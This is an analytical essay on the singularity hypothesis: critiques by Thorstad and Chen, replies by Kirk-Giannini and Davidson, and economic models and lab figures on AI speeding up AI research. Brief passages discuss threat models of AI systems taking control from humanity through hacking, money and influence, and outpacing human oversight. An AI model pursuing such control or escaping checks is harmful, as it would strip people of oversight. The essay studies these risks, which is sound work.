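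The five reasons overlap, so together they give less support than five independent reasons would. Thorstad anticipates the suggestion that performance has risen slowly only because each improvement is harder than the last, and replies that this moves the problem without solving it. He is right, but then the flat performance curves and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would be partly the same evidence. He claims that defenders of an intelligence explosion must provide a strong argument for it, not that he has shown it to be impossible. He then looks for such an argument in Chalmers and Bostrom.

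### Chalmers's evidence

Chalmers offers very little support for the proportionality thesis. He thinks a 10 percent gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs, making the next gain well above 10 percent. As evidence, he says that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

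Thorstad replies that this is a single observation, while the thesis has to hold through many rounds of self-improvement. Chalmers also picked a favourable moment, because many easy discoveries were still left to make in Turing's day. Even someone who expects sharply diminishing returns would expect large gains then.

Thorstad also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent, yet few of them could have designed a computer. Chalmers could speak only of design ability, as his framing in terms of correlated capacities allows. But then the example works only if Turing's machines were good at designing, and it isn't clear that they could design anything. It also requires the gap between Turing and an average person to be small, but the invention of the computer is fairly good evidence that it was large.

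These criticisms are convincing. A defender can point out that the thesis only needs to hold until the machines reach superintelligence, but in the model above, that still takes at least 49 generations with almost no shortfall. The Turing example is evidence about the generation before the first one.

### Bostrom's evidence

Bostrom gives five reasons to expect a system's recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, to stay low. Thorstad finds three of them plausible but modest. The first emulation of a human brain would probably have some easy improvements left in it. A system that has learned from a small collection of documents would benefit from reading the whole Library of Congress. Better hardware would make any system faster or allow more copies to run. But Thorstad asks why these gains would be large enough, or last long enough, to produce superintelligence. He remarks that humanity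 already has the Library of Congress, and that it has improved our abilities only to a limited extent.

Bostrom's other two suggestions are that one clever software insight might be enough, and that progress might jump when a system's general reasoning becomes good enough to improve the system itself. Thorstad says that these merely restate the hope of an explosion. That seems fair for the first suggestion, but the second is closer to a description of Good's mechanism. Researchers can use that description to decide what to test, though it isn't evidence that the mechanism works.

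The most important part of the dispute is whether recalcitrance has been falling. To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom needs it to fall as intelligence rises. He supports this with the assumption behind his graph, that constant effort has been doubling capacity at roughly the pace of Moore's law. Thorstad objects that effort rose eighteenfold and that doubling hardware does not double intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that on Bostrom's own model growth would not even be exponential.

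His point about effort matters less than he suggests. In Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, not for one more doubling. If transistors were the units, the effort needed for each additional unit fell enormously between 1971 and 2014, because 18 times the effort produced millions of times as many transistors. Correcting Bostrom's model for the extra effort lowers its growth exponent from 2 to about 1.8, and intelligence in the model still becomes infinite at a finite date.

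If intelligence rose in a straight line while transistor counts doubled, each unit of intelligence took 18 times as much effort at the end as at the beginning. In that case recalcitrance did rise, and Thorstad's conclusion follows. So the two philosophers disagree mainly about the scale on which to measure intelligence, and we can't determine from the history of chip-making which of them is right.

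Good's argument doesn't extend a trend, but Bostrom extended Moore's law as evidence that the loop would speed up. Chen's warning about trends therefore applies to Bostrom's evidence, though not to the mechanism it is meant to support.

### The weak and strong versions

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, answered the recent critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. When Kirk-Giannini (2025) announced the preprint that July, he wrote that there are more good arguments for the singularity hypothesis, and fewer against it, than many philosophers assume. He and Davidson take the hypothesis to predict a period of rapid progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research.

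They defend it in two ways. First, they separate a weak version from a strong one. In a lecture abstract published by the CNY Humanities Corridor, Kirk-Giannini says that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much stronger arguments for it, and is far less vulnerable to the objections. Second, they defend strong growth directly, with evidence about machine learning and a new mathematical model.

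A weaker claim would be easier to defend. Suppose AI makes AI research ten times as fast for two years, after which progress returns to its old pace. That would yield roughly 20 years of progress in two. This claim is less extraordinary than a thousandfold rise in intelligence, so it needs less evidence. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, as in Thorstad's example, research as a whole could still go up to ten times as fast. The claim doesn't require chips to approach the limits of physics. Linear gains would be enough if 20 years of them took machines past human researchers. Ideas may become harder to find, but Thorstad allows that this may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know.

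Such a burst could be dangerous because the people who test AI systems, write laws about them or defend computer networks against them work at human speed. A safety test that takes a year to develop would be ten years out of date when it was ready. This danger comes from the speed of the change, so it would exist even if the machines never became thousands of times more intelligent than we are.

Other dangers do depend on how far the machines get. Thorstad thinks it is a good thing that some authors now argue for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent disaster, without the singularity hypothesis. But he says that they take on three extra burdens:

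- If powerful systems emerge slowly, rival projects can catch up and people can react, so it is harder to show that one system would come to dominate the world.
- If the systems have only ordinary powers, such as hacking, money and influence, it is harder to show that they could end or permanently cripple humanity.
- If the danger is far off, there is a case for waiting, because safety methods designed for today's systems may be useless for later ones.

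The two-year burst largely avoids the burden about slow emergence, and it avoids the one about waiting if it is likely to begin soon. It doesn't avoid the burden about ordinary powers. A system 20 years ahead of today's might be able to take control from humanity, but that needs a separate argument, whereas the conclusion follows easily for a machine as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. So it is reasonable to call the burst "nearly as worrying" if the worry is that people will lose the ability to check what AI systems do, but the description needs more argument if the worry is extinction.

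### Can copies of one researcher replace a research team?

The strong version requires the research workforce to keep growing as AI improves, and the simplest way to expand it is to run more copies of the same system. One critic of the preprint objected in an online discussion that this wouldn't work, because a language model needs exponentially more computing power for steady gains in accuracy. Kirk-Giannini replied that accuracy is the wrong comparison, because extra copies can work on different problems at the same time instead of all trying to get one answer right.

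He imagined a talented engineer called Ava. If a company could duplicate her, he argued, the copies would help about as much as the same number of new recruits. The copies would start with identical ideas and training, but they could retrain and develop new ideas, as people do. A company that keeps hiring, on the other hand, has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates.

The critic accepted this for a few copies but not for thousands. A company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots, the critic argued, and science depends on disagreement between people who think differently.

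Both could be right at different scales. If a thousand copies did only as much as 300 varied researchers, that would still be a large increase for most laboratories. But if each doubling of the workforce added less than the one before, total output might eventually fall behind the growing difficulty of the research. Kirk-Giannini's comparison with hiring shows that copying is a good way to expand a research team, but not that expanding one by any method keeps working indefinitely.

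### Defence or retreat?

Thorstad criticizes the weak version in a podcast interview recorded in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He complains that people have begun to promote a "weak singularity hypothesis" on which AI will improve until it reaches general intelligence, with no claim that its growth will accelerate or that it will end up orders of magnitude above us. He doesn't name them, but the phrase matches the one in the preprint that appeared three months earlier. He says that people are free to make this claim, but that it is an entirely different one and needs its own discussion. He thinks they use the word "weak" to retreat from what singularitarians used to say, and that they cite nobody for the definition because nobody had used the term that way.

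Thorstad is right that the claims differ. A hypothesis without accelerating growth isn't a singularity hypothesis by the definition he takes from Eden and colleagues. Nor would a burst of progress that ended at about the human level be an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, since Good expected human intelligence to fall far behind. Anyone who answers Thorstad by arguing for such a burst has conceded his conclusion.

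But by 2007, Yudkowsky had already paired each of his three ideas with a modest version, and Chalmers defended a moderate sense of "singularity" in 2010. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses the words "weak" and "strong", though for different claims. It defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong one as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. Thorstad's target falls between the two, because a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a person far exceeds human intelligence, but its intelligence is still finite. Such labels don't identify the claim, so a defender who uses one has to say how fast the growth is and where it stops.

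The charge of backing away also doesn't fit Kirk-Giannini and Davidson very well, because they defend the strong version too. Thorstad acknowledges in the interview with Into AI Safety that some people have tried to build models to counter his argument, though he says he has met other responses more often. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's case includes a new model.

Critics can still insist that anyone who retreats to the weak version when the objections get difficult stop using conclusions that need the strong one. In the interview, Thorstad describes some people who say they don't need the singularity hypothesis, but who also believe that the risk of human extinction is very high this century and that, if we survive, it will fall ten-thousandfold or more and stay low for about a billion years. When he asks what would make the risk fall so far, they tell him that AI will quickly become intelligent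 enough to protect us from everything else. That answer depends on the strong version, because 20 years of progress in two would not be enough to support it.

The unsigned abstract of AI & Humanity Lab's *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a more openly modest position. It describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but presents it as credible that self-improvement could quickly change the abilities of AI systems enough to matter for safety. This position gives up the mouse comparison but keeps the reason for taking precautions, which is most of what S2 requires.

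Chen, who doesn't rule out superhuman machines, could accept nearly all of that. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson don't appear to have answered his trilemma by name, and defenders of the weak version hardly need to, since that version requires neither an infinite quantity nor endless exponential growth. Chen doesn't discuss how much faster AI research would go if AI systems did most of it. Researchers can start to measure that long before any machine is superhuman.

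## What has been measured about AI speeding up AI research

Economists had an equation for the speed of research long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1995, Charles Jones proposed that technology, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where L is the number of researchers and δ sets how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve falls by about 30 percent every time A doubles. With a fixed number of people, growth therefore keeps slowing down, which is Thorstad's fishing pond in mathematical form.

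Now let AI systems do the research, and let A be their efficiency, meaning how much research they do with a given amount of computing power. Doubling their efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. As Ord sets out, the amount of AI labour is then C × A, where C is the computing power available. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C is fixed, this is the growth equation discussed under the first horn, with growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Progress speeds up if p > 1, that is, if λ > β.

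Many researchers instead report the return to research effort, r = λ/β, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so p and r have the same threshold. They are different numbers, though, and some papers, including Ord's, use the letter r for the growth exponent, so readers have to check which one a paper means.

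The table compares two cases. In both, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research effort, r | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Growth exponent, p | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 93% | 115% |
| Time for ten doublings | 3.7 years | 10.1 years |

Ten doublings at a constant pace would take five years. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on, since the second doubling takes 5.6 months in one and 6.9 months in the other. An r above 1 also doesn't guarantee sudden acceleration. When r is 1.2 in this example, efficiency has to grow about a thousandfold before the growth rate doubles.

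Ord points out that the equation strictly describes an efficiency explosion, in which the machines become cheaper to run and more numerous but no more intelligent. He considers it something of a lower bound, because the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that helped more.

### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) did this calculation for the whole US economy in *Estimating Idea Production*. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research inputs by 5.15 percent, so r was about 0.27. A more elaborate statistical model gave 0.25. If AI research had returns this low, replacing people with machines would not come close to producing an explosion.

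Software has higher returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds an estimate to earlier ones by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Field | Researchers | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
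| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several kinds of software | Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 |
| Running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the six ranges include values above and below 1. The range for language models, which is the most relevant to today's AI, starts just above 1.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also took figures from Erdil and colleagues for *Rebooting the Singularity*. A reader of the preprint noticed that it gave an r of 1.51 for linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan within given limits, but the source's middle estimate was 1.077. The preprint also put the bottom of a 90 percent interval at 0.082 instead of 0.82. Kirk-Giannini agreed that the figures needed correcting and said he had meant to use the source's simpler estimates, which he thought less sensitive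 to the choice of statistical model. The misplaced decimal point made the evidence look weaker than it was, but the higher r put linear programming comfortably above the threshold instead of barely above it.

Even a precise value of r would not determine the pace of an explosion, because the pace depends on λ and β separately. For example, r is 1.2 if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, which makes p 1.1, but also if λ is 0.12 and β is 0.1, which makes p only 1.02. Researchers can rarely estimate the two exponents separately from historical data, because research effort and technology usually rise together. In the US data the correlation between the two is 0.974, and Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 years of data about as useful for separating the exponents as three years would be without the correlation.

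Researchers also disagree about how fast AI software has become more efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that research effort at the leading laboratories has tripled every year, and lists published estimates of yearly efficiency gains from 1.5-fold to tenfold. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites another estimate of about sixfold. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort gives very different values of r depending on which estimate is used.

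| Yearly gain in efficiency | r, if research effort triples every year |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (training small models) | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (training the largest models) | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 |

Estimates differ partly because some cover only a model's initial training, while others include every later improvement. Chen could fairly call this underdetermination, since the same record is compatible with progress either fizzling out or accelerating. But this uncertainty is easier to reduce than uncertainty about a distant ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues say laboratories could help by publishing how much computing power they have used to train their models since 2024.

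All these values of r come from research done mostly by people. Applying them to an AI workforce assumes that extra copies of an AI system add to research the way extra people have.

### Whether copies add up like people

Kirk-Giannini used the example of Ava, the duplicated engineer, to defend this assumption. In his model with Davidson, the number of AI researchers is proportional to effective compute (computing power multiplied by efficiency) raised to the power γ (gamma), which is 1 by default. He concedes that γ isn't 1 by definition, but is confident that it is close to 1 for an AI researcher as flexible as a human one.

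A slightly lower value could decide whether progress accelerates. With γ included, p becomes 1 + γλ − β, so progress accelerates only if γ × r is above 1. Suppose again that a thousand copies do as much research as 300 varied people, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.83. If r is 1.2, then γ × r is about 0.99, and progress no longer accelerates.

Tadepalli objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. If it were one, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The same doubt applies to many copies of a mediocre AI system, because some tasks may be beyond all of them. Kirk-Giannini can reply that he means copies of a talented researcher, but then his argument applies only once an AI system that talented exists.

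Time can also limit what a large research workforce achieves, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. The economist Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI has taken over the research (July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, 2026). Such limits would appear as a low value of λ in Jones's equation.

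### Whether computing power would hold research back

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their number grows while the number of chips stays fixed, they may spend their time waiting to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily labour can replace computing power in research.

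If σ is above 1, extra thought can make up for missing experiments, and an explosion requires only that r be above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power caps research effort. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the two inputs start out equally important, even unlimited labour can only double research effort. With σ below 1, an explosion would be possible only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

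In the borderline case, where σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If that is also labour's share of research spending, r would have to exceed about 3, which is higher than any central estimate for software in the earlier table.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of people and computing power between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing power look like good substitutes.

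But the companies' best models also grew, so a near-full-size experiment came to need more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

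The estimates lead to opposite conclusions, and 27 observations, one for each company in each year, are too few to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing power as training did. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio has changed, because the assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that makes the figure of a third look doubtful, since it attributes 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the estimates if the true ratio had stayed the same, but nobody has published enough figures to check whether it did.

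One reply to the bottleneck objection is that good researchers need fewer large experiments, because they choose experiments more carefully and test ideas on small models before extrapolating to big ones. Whitfill and Wu include extrapolation in their model and find that a fixed benefit from it doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. So this reply works only if AI systems keep getting better at extrapolating. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it improves the full-size models as much as it improves the experiments that have to keep up with them.

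The computing power available for training could impose a separate limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss findings by Hans Gundlach and others that better algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a new algorithm would be useless until someone had enough computing power to exploit it. A software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips would then stall, however high r was, unless one of Forethought's broader loops supplied more or better chips.

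### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks and shows that AI systems must become more efficient quickly enough at the tasks they can already do, and that the share of tasks only people can do must also shrink quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks delay the rest of the research, and if AI only takes on more tasks, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more work.

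In this model, an explosion doesn't require AI to take over all research. People always keep some tasks, but their share can shrink fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. So the tenth of the work that can't be sped up in Thorstad's example is a permanent obstacle only if that share doesn't shrink.

Each condition has its own return, which must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency at 1.07, the figure in the table of estimates, and the return for the range of tasks at 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The second estimate relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. The 60 percent figure is based on the lengths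 of METR's 96 test tasks. Real research may include many more long projects than the test does, in which case each doubling would automate less.

Tadepalli then drew random values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. The draws only represent how widely the published estimates vary, so Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so a bottleneck there could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold.

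A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the draws. The speed of efficiency gains accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest gains and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate how strong the feedback is while people still do much of the research. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which is close to Chen's literal sense. They instead estimate whether there is "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would speed up even if the supply of researchers, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing.

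In their model, a gain in AI capabilities increases research effort, research effort makes algorithms more efficient, and efficient algorithms increase capabilities again. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

- They take the return to research effort to be 1, assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple every year.
- They estimate that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index.
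- They have almost no direct evidence about how much research effort rises with each point on the index.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. Given the other two numbers, that requires each point on the index to raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

One rough comparison uses two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, so the loop has had a little over half the strength it needs.

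The true figure for the whole period is probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and engineers working four times as fast won't quadruple a company's research if it also needs more chips. If the real gain was twofold, that is only about 4 percent per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the effect of each point. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. Each of the last four would then raise productivity by 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

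Feedback below the threshold for an explosion can still speed up progress a great deal. If the feedback stayed at a little over half the threshold strength, and staff and computing power kept growing at constant rates, the equations imply that efficiency would eventually grow more than twice as fast as without the feedback. Growth would settle at a new constant rate instead of exploding, but there would be much less time to test each new system.

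### The laboratories' own figures

Much of the direct evidence comes from the companies that build these systems. They choose what to publish, and outsiders usually can't check it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how the company's staff moved from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues report two of its figures. The amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

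OpenAI reports a similar shift. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. The company's September report, *Research acceleration*, includes a chart of its staff's use of coding agents, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) highlights. The report also announces that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction.

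These figures show that the companies use AI much more than before, but they don't measure how much faster research has become. Adding eight times as much code doesn't necessarily mean making discoveries eight times as fast. Technical workers who answered a METR survey in 2026 estimated their own productivity gains at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the estimate from Anthropic's staff. An earlier experiment found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers less productive.

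Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research AI has taken over. According to Tadepalli, it divided its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each kind by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated those tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and has published only the overall shares, so other researchers can't repeat the measurement.

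Anthropic has also said that it has found no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress. This is consistent with Claude leading 26 percent of the work. Suppose that work took no staff time, and staff spread themselves over the other 74 percent. If research needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, it would go only about 1.35 times as fast, and a twofold gain would require AI to do half the work. The limit is higher if researchers can do more of the automated tasks in place of the others. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions it is about 2.2 times, but only with unlimited computing power to run the AI systems.

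Epoch AI's index has risen steadily since late 2024, which also fits Anthropic's finding and doesn't depend on the companies' surveys. A steady rise doesn't rule out a contribution from AI, because in Jones's equation progress slows unless research effort keeps growing. AI may have supplied some of the extra effort needed to keep the index rising at the same rate.

### Faster progress at some things

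The feedback loop only requires AI systems to get better at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. They expect a self-sustaining acceleration in narrow capabilities first, mainly in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. Chalmers called this possibility a correlation obstacle.

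In tests, AI models are already better at some parts of AI research than others. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who have had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but solve few complex debugging problems.

Such unevenness could make an acceleration short-lived. Suppose a model's training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient would make training as a whole slightly less than twice as efficient. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Software that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient. Genewein and colleagues expect some kind of limit to slow growth eventually, but they say nobody knows at what point this would happen when AI automates AI research.

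Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow acceleration could still spread, because an AI system working only to raise its test scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it in many other fields. Without such a discovery, AI could meet their condition for self-sustaining acceleration and still not produce the explosion Good described, which requires machines that outdo people at every intellectual activity.

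## Third horn: the charge that the concept is meaningless

Chen argues that a singularitarian who can defend neither a literal nor a metaphorical sense of "technological singularity" must admit that the phrase is nonsense. S1 and S2 both contain the phrase, so they would be meaningless too. Chen adds that they would be unfalsifiable and therefore pseudoscientific, and that we should get rid of the concept. He links this horn to a school of thought called "Baloney", a name that comes from a post on the mathematician John Baez's blog.

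P4 is only a conditional about what follows if the concept is nonsense, so a defender can accept it. A critic must also show that the concept is nonsense, and Chen offers little evidence for that. He points out that nobody has produced a generally accepted definition, that some singularitarians yearn for transcendence, and that they have a naive view of intelligence. All of this could be true even if the concept is meaningful. Chen also explains that people who use the phrase loosely mean a technological event that radically changes civilization before about 2050. That definition is vague, but clear enough for most readers to agree that no such event has happened yet.

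### What Popper's test is for

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes Popper's early work as an attempt to distinguish scientific theories from metaphysical or mythological claims. Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would show it is false. "All swans are white" passes this test because one black swan would refute it, while "Everything happens for a reason" fails because no observation could conflict with it.

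Popper did not intend falsifiability as a test of meaning. In the 1930s the philosophers of the Vienna Circle proposed such a test, under which a statement about the world is meaningful only if observations could verify it. Popper insisted that unfalsifiable statements can be meaningful. Nobody could refute "somewhere in the universe there is an animal with seven eyes", because no search would ever be complete, but everyone understands it. "One day there will be an intelligence explosion" is of the same kind, because however long we wait without seeing one, it could still come. Adding a deadline makes it falsifiable without changing what "intelligence explosion" means.

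Chen's step from "meaningless" to "pseudoscientific" misuses the falsifiability test. A meaningless statement fails the test only because it makes no claim that could be refuted. Pseudoscience does make claims about the world, but its defenders protect them from the evidence, as astrologers do when they explain away every failed horoscope.

S2 fails the test for another reason, which is that it concerns what people ought to do. No observation could refute "parents ought to vaccinate their children" either, though observations can refute the medical claims behind it. Similarly, evidence can undermine S2 by showing there is nothing to prepare for.

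### Meaningless, vague or impossible to check

Someone who calls S1 unfalsifiable could be making any of three complaints, which need different answers.

| Complaint | Everyday example | Could the claim be true? | What would answer the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words mean nothing | "Tuesday is heavier than green" | No, and it can't be false either | An explanation of the words |
| The claim is too vague to test | "This town will soon be much bigger" | Yes | A number and a date |
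| Nobody can carry out the test | "An even number of birds flew over Rome on the day Caesar died" | Yes | An indirect test, if there is one |

A meaningless sentence has no probability, so it can't be improbable. Chen calls the singularity "probably downright false" only in its metaphorical sense, so he doesn't contradict himself. But a critic who agrees with that verdict can't also call the concept meaningless. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) is such a critic, although Chen cites him while discussing "Baloney". *The Singularity May Never Be Near* defines the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, quickly exceeding ours by orders of magnitude. It then gives six arguments that this is unlikely, which would be impossible if the idea had no content. Similarly, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000,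 and people can agree that he was wrong only because they know roughly what he predicted.

Vagueness is a more serious complaint. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden (2016) recalls that by 2009 he and his colleagues could not tell what the critics were attacking. Believers disagreed about whether the singularity was an event or a period, whether it had happened before, and whether the superior minds would be machines or enhanced people. After co-editing the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, he concluded that all careful accounts share three elements: accelerating growth, a sharp break in human history, and superintelligence. Critics can reject one element and accept the others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to think the change will matter more than earlier steps in cosmic evolution.

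Eden's finding is good evidence that the word has a shared core of meaning, but none of the three elements is quantified. He also describes superintelligence as the level at which traditional measures of intelligence stop working, so it is hard to say when a machine has reached that level.

Hutter gives some support to the complaint that nobody could check whether an intelligence explosion had happened. He imagines a society of simulated minds running on ever faster computers. If everything in the simulation speeds up equally, its inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see activity too fast to follow. Eventually it looks like noise to them, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from randomness. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable, and asks whether one would have happened at all if nobody inside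 or outside the simulation experienced it.

But he accepts that outsiders would see the speedup, and possibly a rise in intelligence up to a certain point. If the simulated society kept acquiring matter to build more computers, outsiders would also soon have to compete with it for resources. S1 requires only that these early stages be observable. Outsiders could observe them without understanding the society's reasoning, just as a chess player can tell that a program has won without following how it chose its moves.

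### Can something without a measure explode?

The strongest version of the third horn concerns the word "intelligence". Only a quantity can grow exponentially or hyperbolically, and there is no agreed way to measure intelligence, so the claim that it will explode may have no definite meaning. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists measurement first among Walsh's counterarguments. Walsh calls his version a "quibble". He observes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and then assumes that some reasonable scale exists.

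Ord argues there are really two problems. One is that people disagree about what intelligence is. Most AI tests measure what a system can do, but the AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a million practice games to reach that level and the other needed a hundred. On Chollet's view, the second is more intelligent.

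People also disagree about whether faster thinking counts as greater intelligence. Walsh says that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that most intelligence tests are timed, so extra speed would raise a score. He even thinks a dog could possibly learn to play decent chess if someone had thousands of years to train it. He offers no evidence that comes close to showing this, but his point about timed tests is correct. Someone who measures intelligence by such tests will count a speed explosion as an intelligence explosion, but Chalmers and Hutter do not.

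The other problem would remain even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart they are. Suppose four successive machines score 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 on one scale. On a logarithmic scale, they score 0, 1, 2 and 3. The order is the same, but the scores explode on the first scale and rise steadily on the second. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version. He therefore restricts it to measures that fit our intuitive sense of how much more intelligent one system is than another. The restriction is reasonable, but we can't rely much on intuition to compare minds far beyond our own.

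The choice of scale matters less for the consequences. On the logarithmic scale seismologists use, an earthquake of magnitude 9 is only two points above one of magnitude 7, but it releases about 1,000 times as much energy. Similarly, if machines could do a year of a laboratory's research in a week, people would have to deal with the results whatever scale they used to measure intelligence.

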